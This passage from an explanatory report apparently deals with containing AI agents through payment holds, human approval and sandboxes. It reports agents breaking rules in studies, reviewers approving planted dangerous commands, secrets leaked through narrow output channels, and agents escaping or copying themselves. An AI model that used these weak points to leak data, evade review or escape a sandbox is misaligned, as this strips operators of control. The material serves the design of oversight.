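The hold therefore serves the same purpose as the separation distance at a light curtain, and the designer needs a margin for the same reason. If detection takes two minutes on a bad day, a 30-second hold lets 4,500 payments through. Delay is better than distance in one way, because an operator can cancel a payment during the hold but can't undo a blow from a machine's arm.

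Holding each payment for 30 seconds need not reduce the number processed per second. At 50 payments per second, the hold just keeps 1,500 of them in a queue. But delays add up when an agent has to complete steps in order. If each of 20 steps waits 30 seconds, a job that might otherwise take a few seconds takes ten minutes. Operators can limit the delay by holding only actions that are hard to undo. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a similar proposal from Microsoft to send human reviewers only the actions with a high impact or an uncertain outcome.

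A hold also doesn't prevent harm if nobody notices the problem before the hold ends. If an agent pays the right amount to the wrong supplier, the mistake may go unnoticed until the right supplier complains a month later, and no business would hold every payment that long. Lampson's leaky program is even harder to catch because it leaves no sign of the leak.

Delay can weaken persuasion, though it doesn't remove it. In one experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues made the AI write about as slowly and briefly as the human debaters. It took about 90 seconds per message instead of less than one second, and used about 55 words instead of 294. The AI lost its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching, but was still as persuasive as they were. Because the experiment changed speed and length together, it can't show the effect of delay alone.

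### Reviewers who approve too readily

Someone or something has to decide which held actions to cancel. Most testers in Anthropic's coding experiment approved a planted dangerous command, and they grew less careful as the requests kept coming. Anthropic also reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

Human approval also seems to do worse than an automated check in real work. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly ask for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This was not a controlled comparison, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

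Some approval requests give the reviewer little chance of spotting a harmful action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions.

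The problem is older than AI agents. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias in aviation and medical diagnosis, where people tend to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when agents work faster than their reviewers can check, scrutiny may weaken long before a failure reveals the decline.

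However, automation bias varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are, so a better-designed review might catch more. Lee and colleagues tested several kinds of scripted user on the three open-weight models in their study, all of which had instructions to keep going:

| Supervision | Runs that broke the rules |
|---|---|
| No user | 68.8% |
| User who says to carry on and expresses trust | 65.3% |
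| User who asks why the agent is confident in its last action | 41.7% |

The trusting user made no clear difference. The questioning user brought the violation rate almost back to the 38.9% that the same models had shown without the extra push, even though the questions didn't hint at the rules. Few people will question an agent at every step for hours, so the researchers also tried telling agents to keep written notes on what they were doing and why. With no user present, keeping notes lowered the rate from 51.4% to 35.4% across the models tested, although one model kept its notes and broke the rules as often as before.

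An operator can measure how well reviewers are working by occasionally planting a harmless request that looks dangerous, as Anthropic did. This is equivalent to rechecking a robot's stopping time. If reviewers approve most of the planted requests, a longer hold won't help, because they will still approve the requests that really are dangerous.

### Leaky fences and narrow tasks

Physical boundaries are imperfect too. Most of the robot deaths that Layne found involved maintenance, mines let vehicles in by permission all day, and people climb over railway fences. Engineers kept the fences because they still prevent a lot of harm, so an occasional escape is a weak argument against sandboxes. A stronger argument is that some escapes could do far more damage than a robot arm that gets past its fence, for instance if the agent can copy itself.

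Much also depends on the task. Suppose a company uses an agent to compare invoices with orders, and the agent can output only "pay", "reject" or "refer to a person" for each invoice. The agent runs in a sandbox with no network connection, and the company makes the payments the next morning.

This agent meets most of the six conditions. It can answer each invoice with only one of three words, which leaves little room to persuade anyone. The company has all night to stop a bad payment, only invoices go in and only those words come out, and nobody else controls the sandbox. An ordinary program can compare the amounts again before any money moves, which gives the staff the kind of feedback Jones and colleagues' participants needed. The agent could still try to leak a secret through its choice of words, but each answer carries at most about 1.6 bits, so leaking a 256-bit digital key would take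 at least 162 invoices.

The agent might still try to get out, but this design leaves it very few means of doing so. The company would give up much of that protection if it also let the agent email suppliers about invoices that don't match, because an email can contain anything and the reader may believe it.
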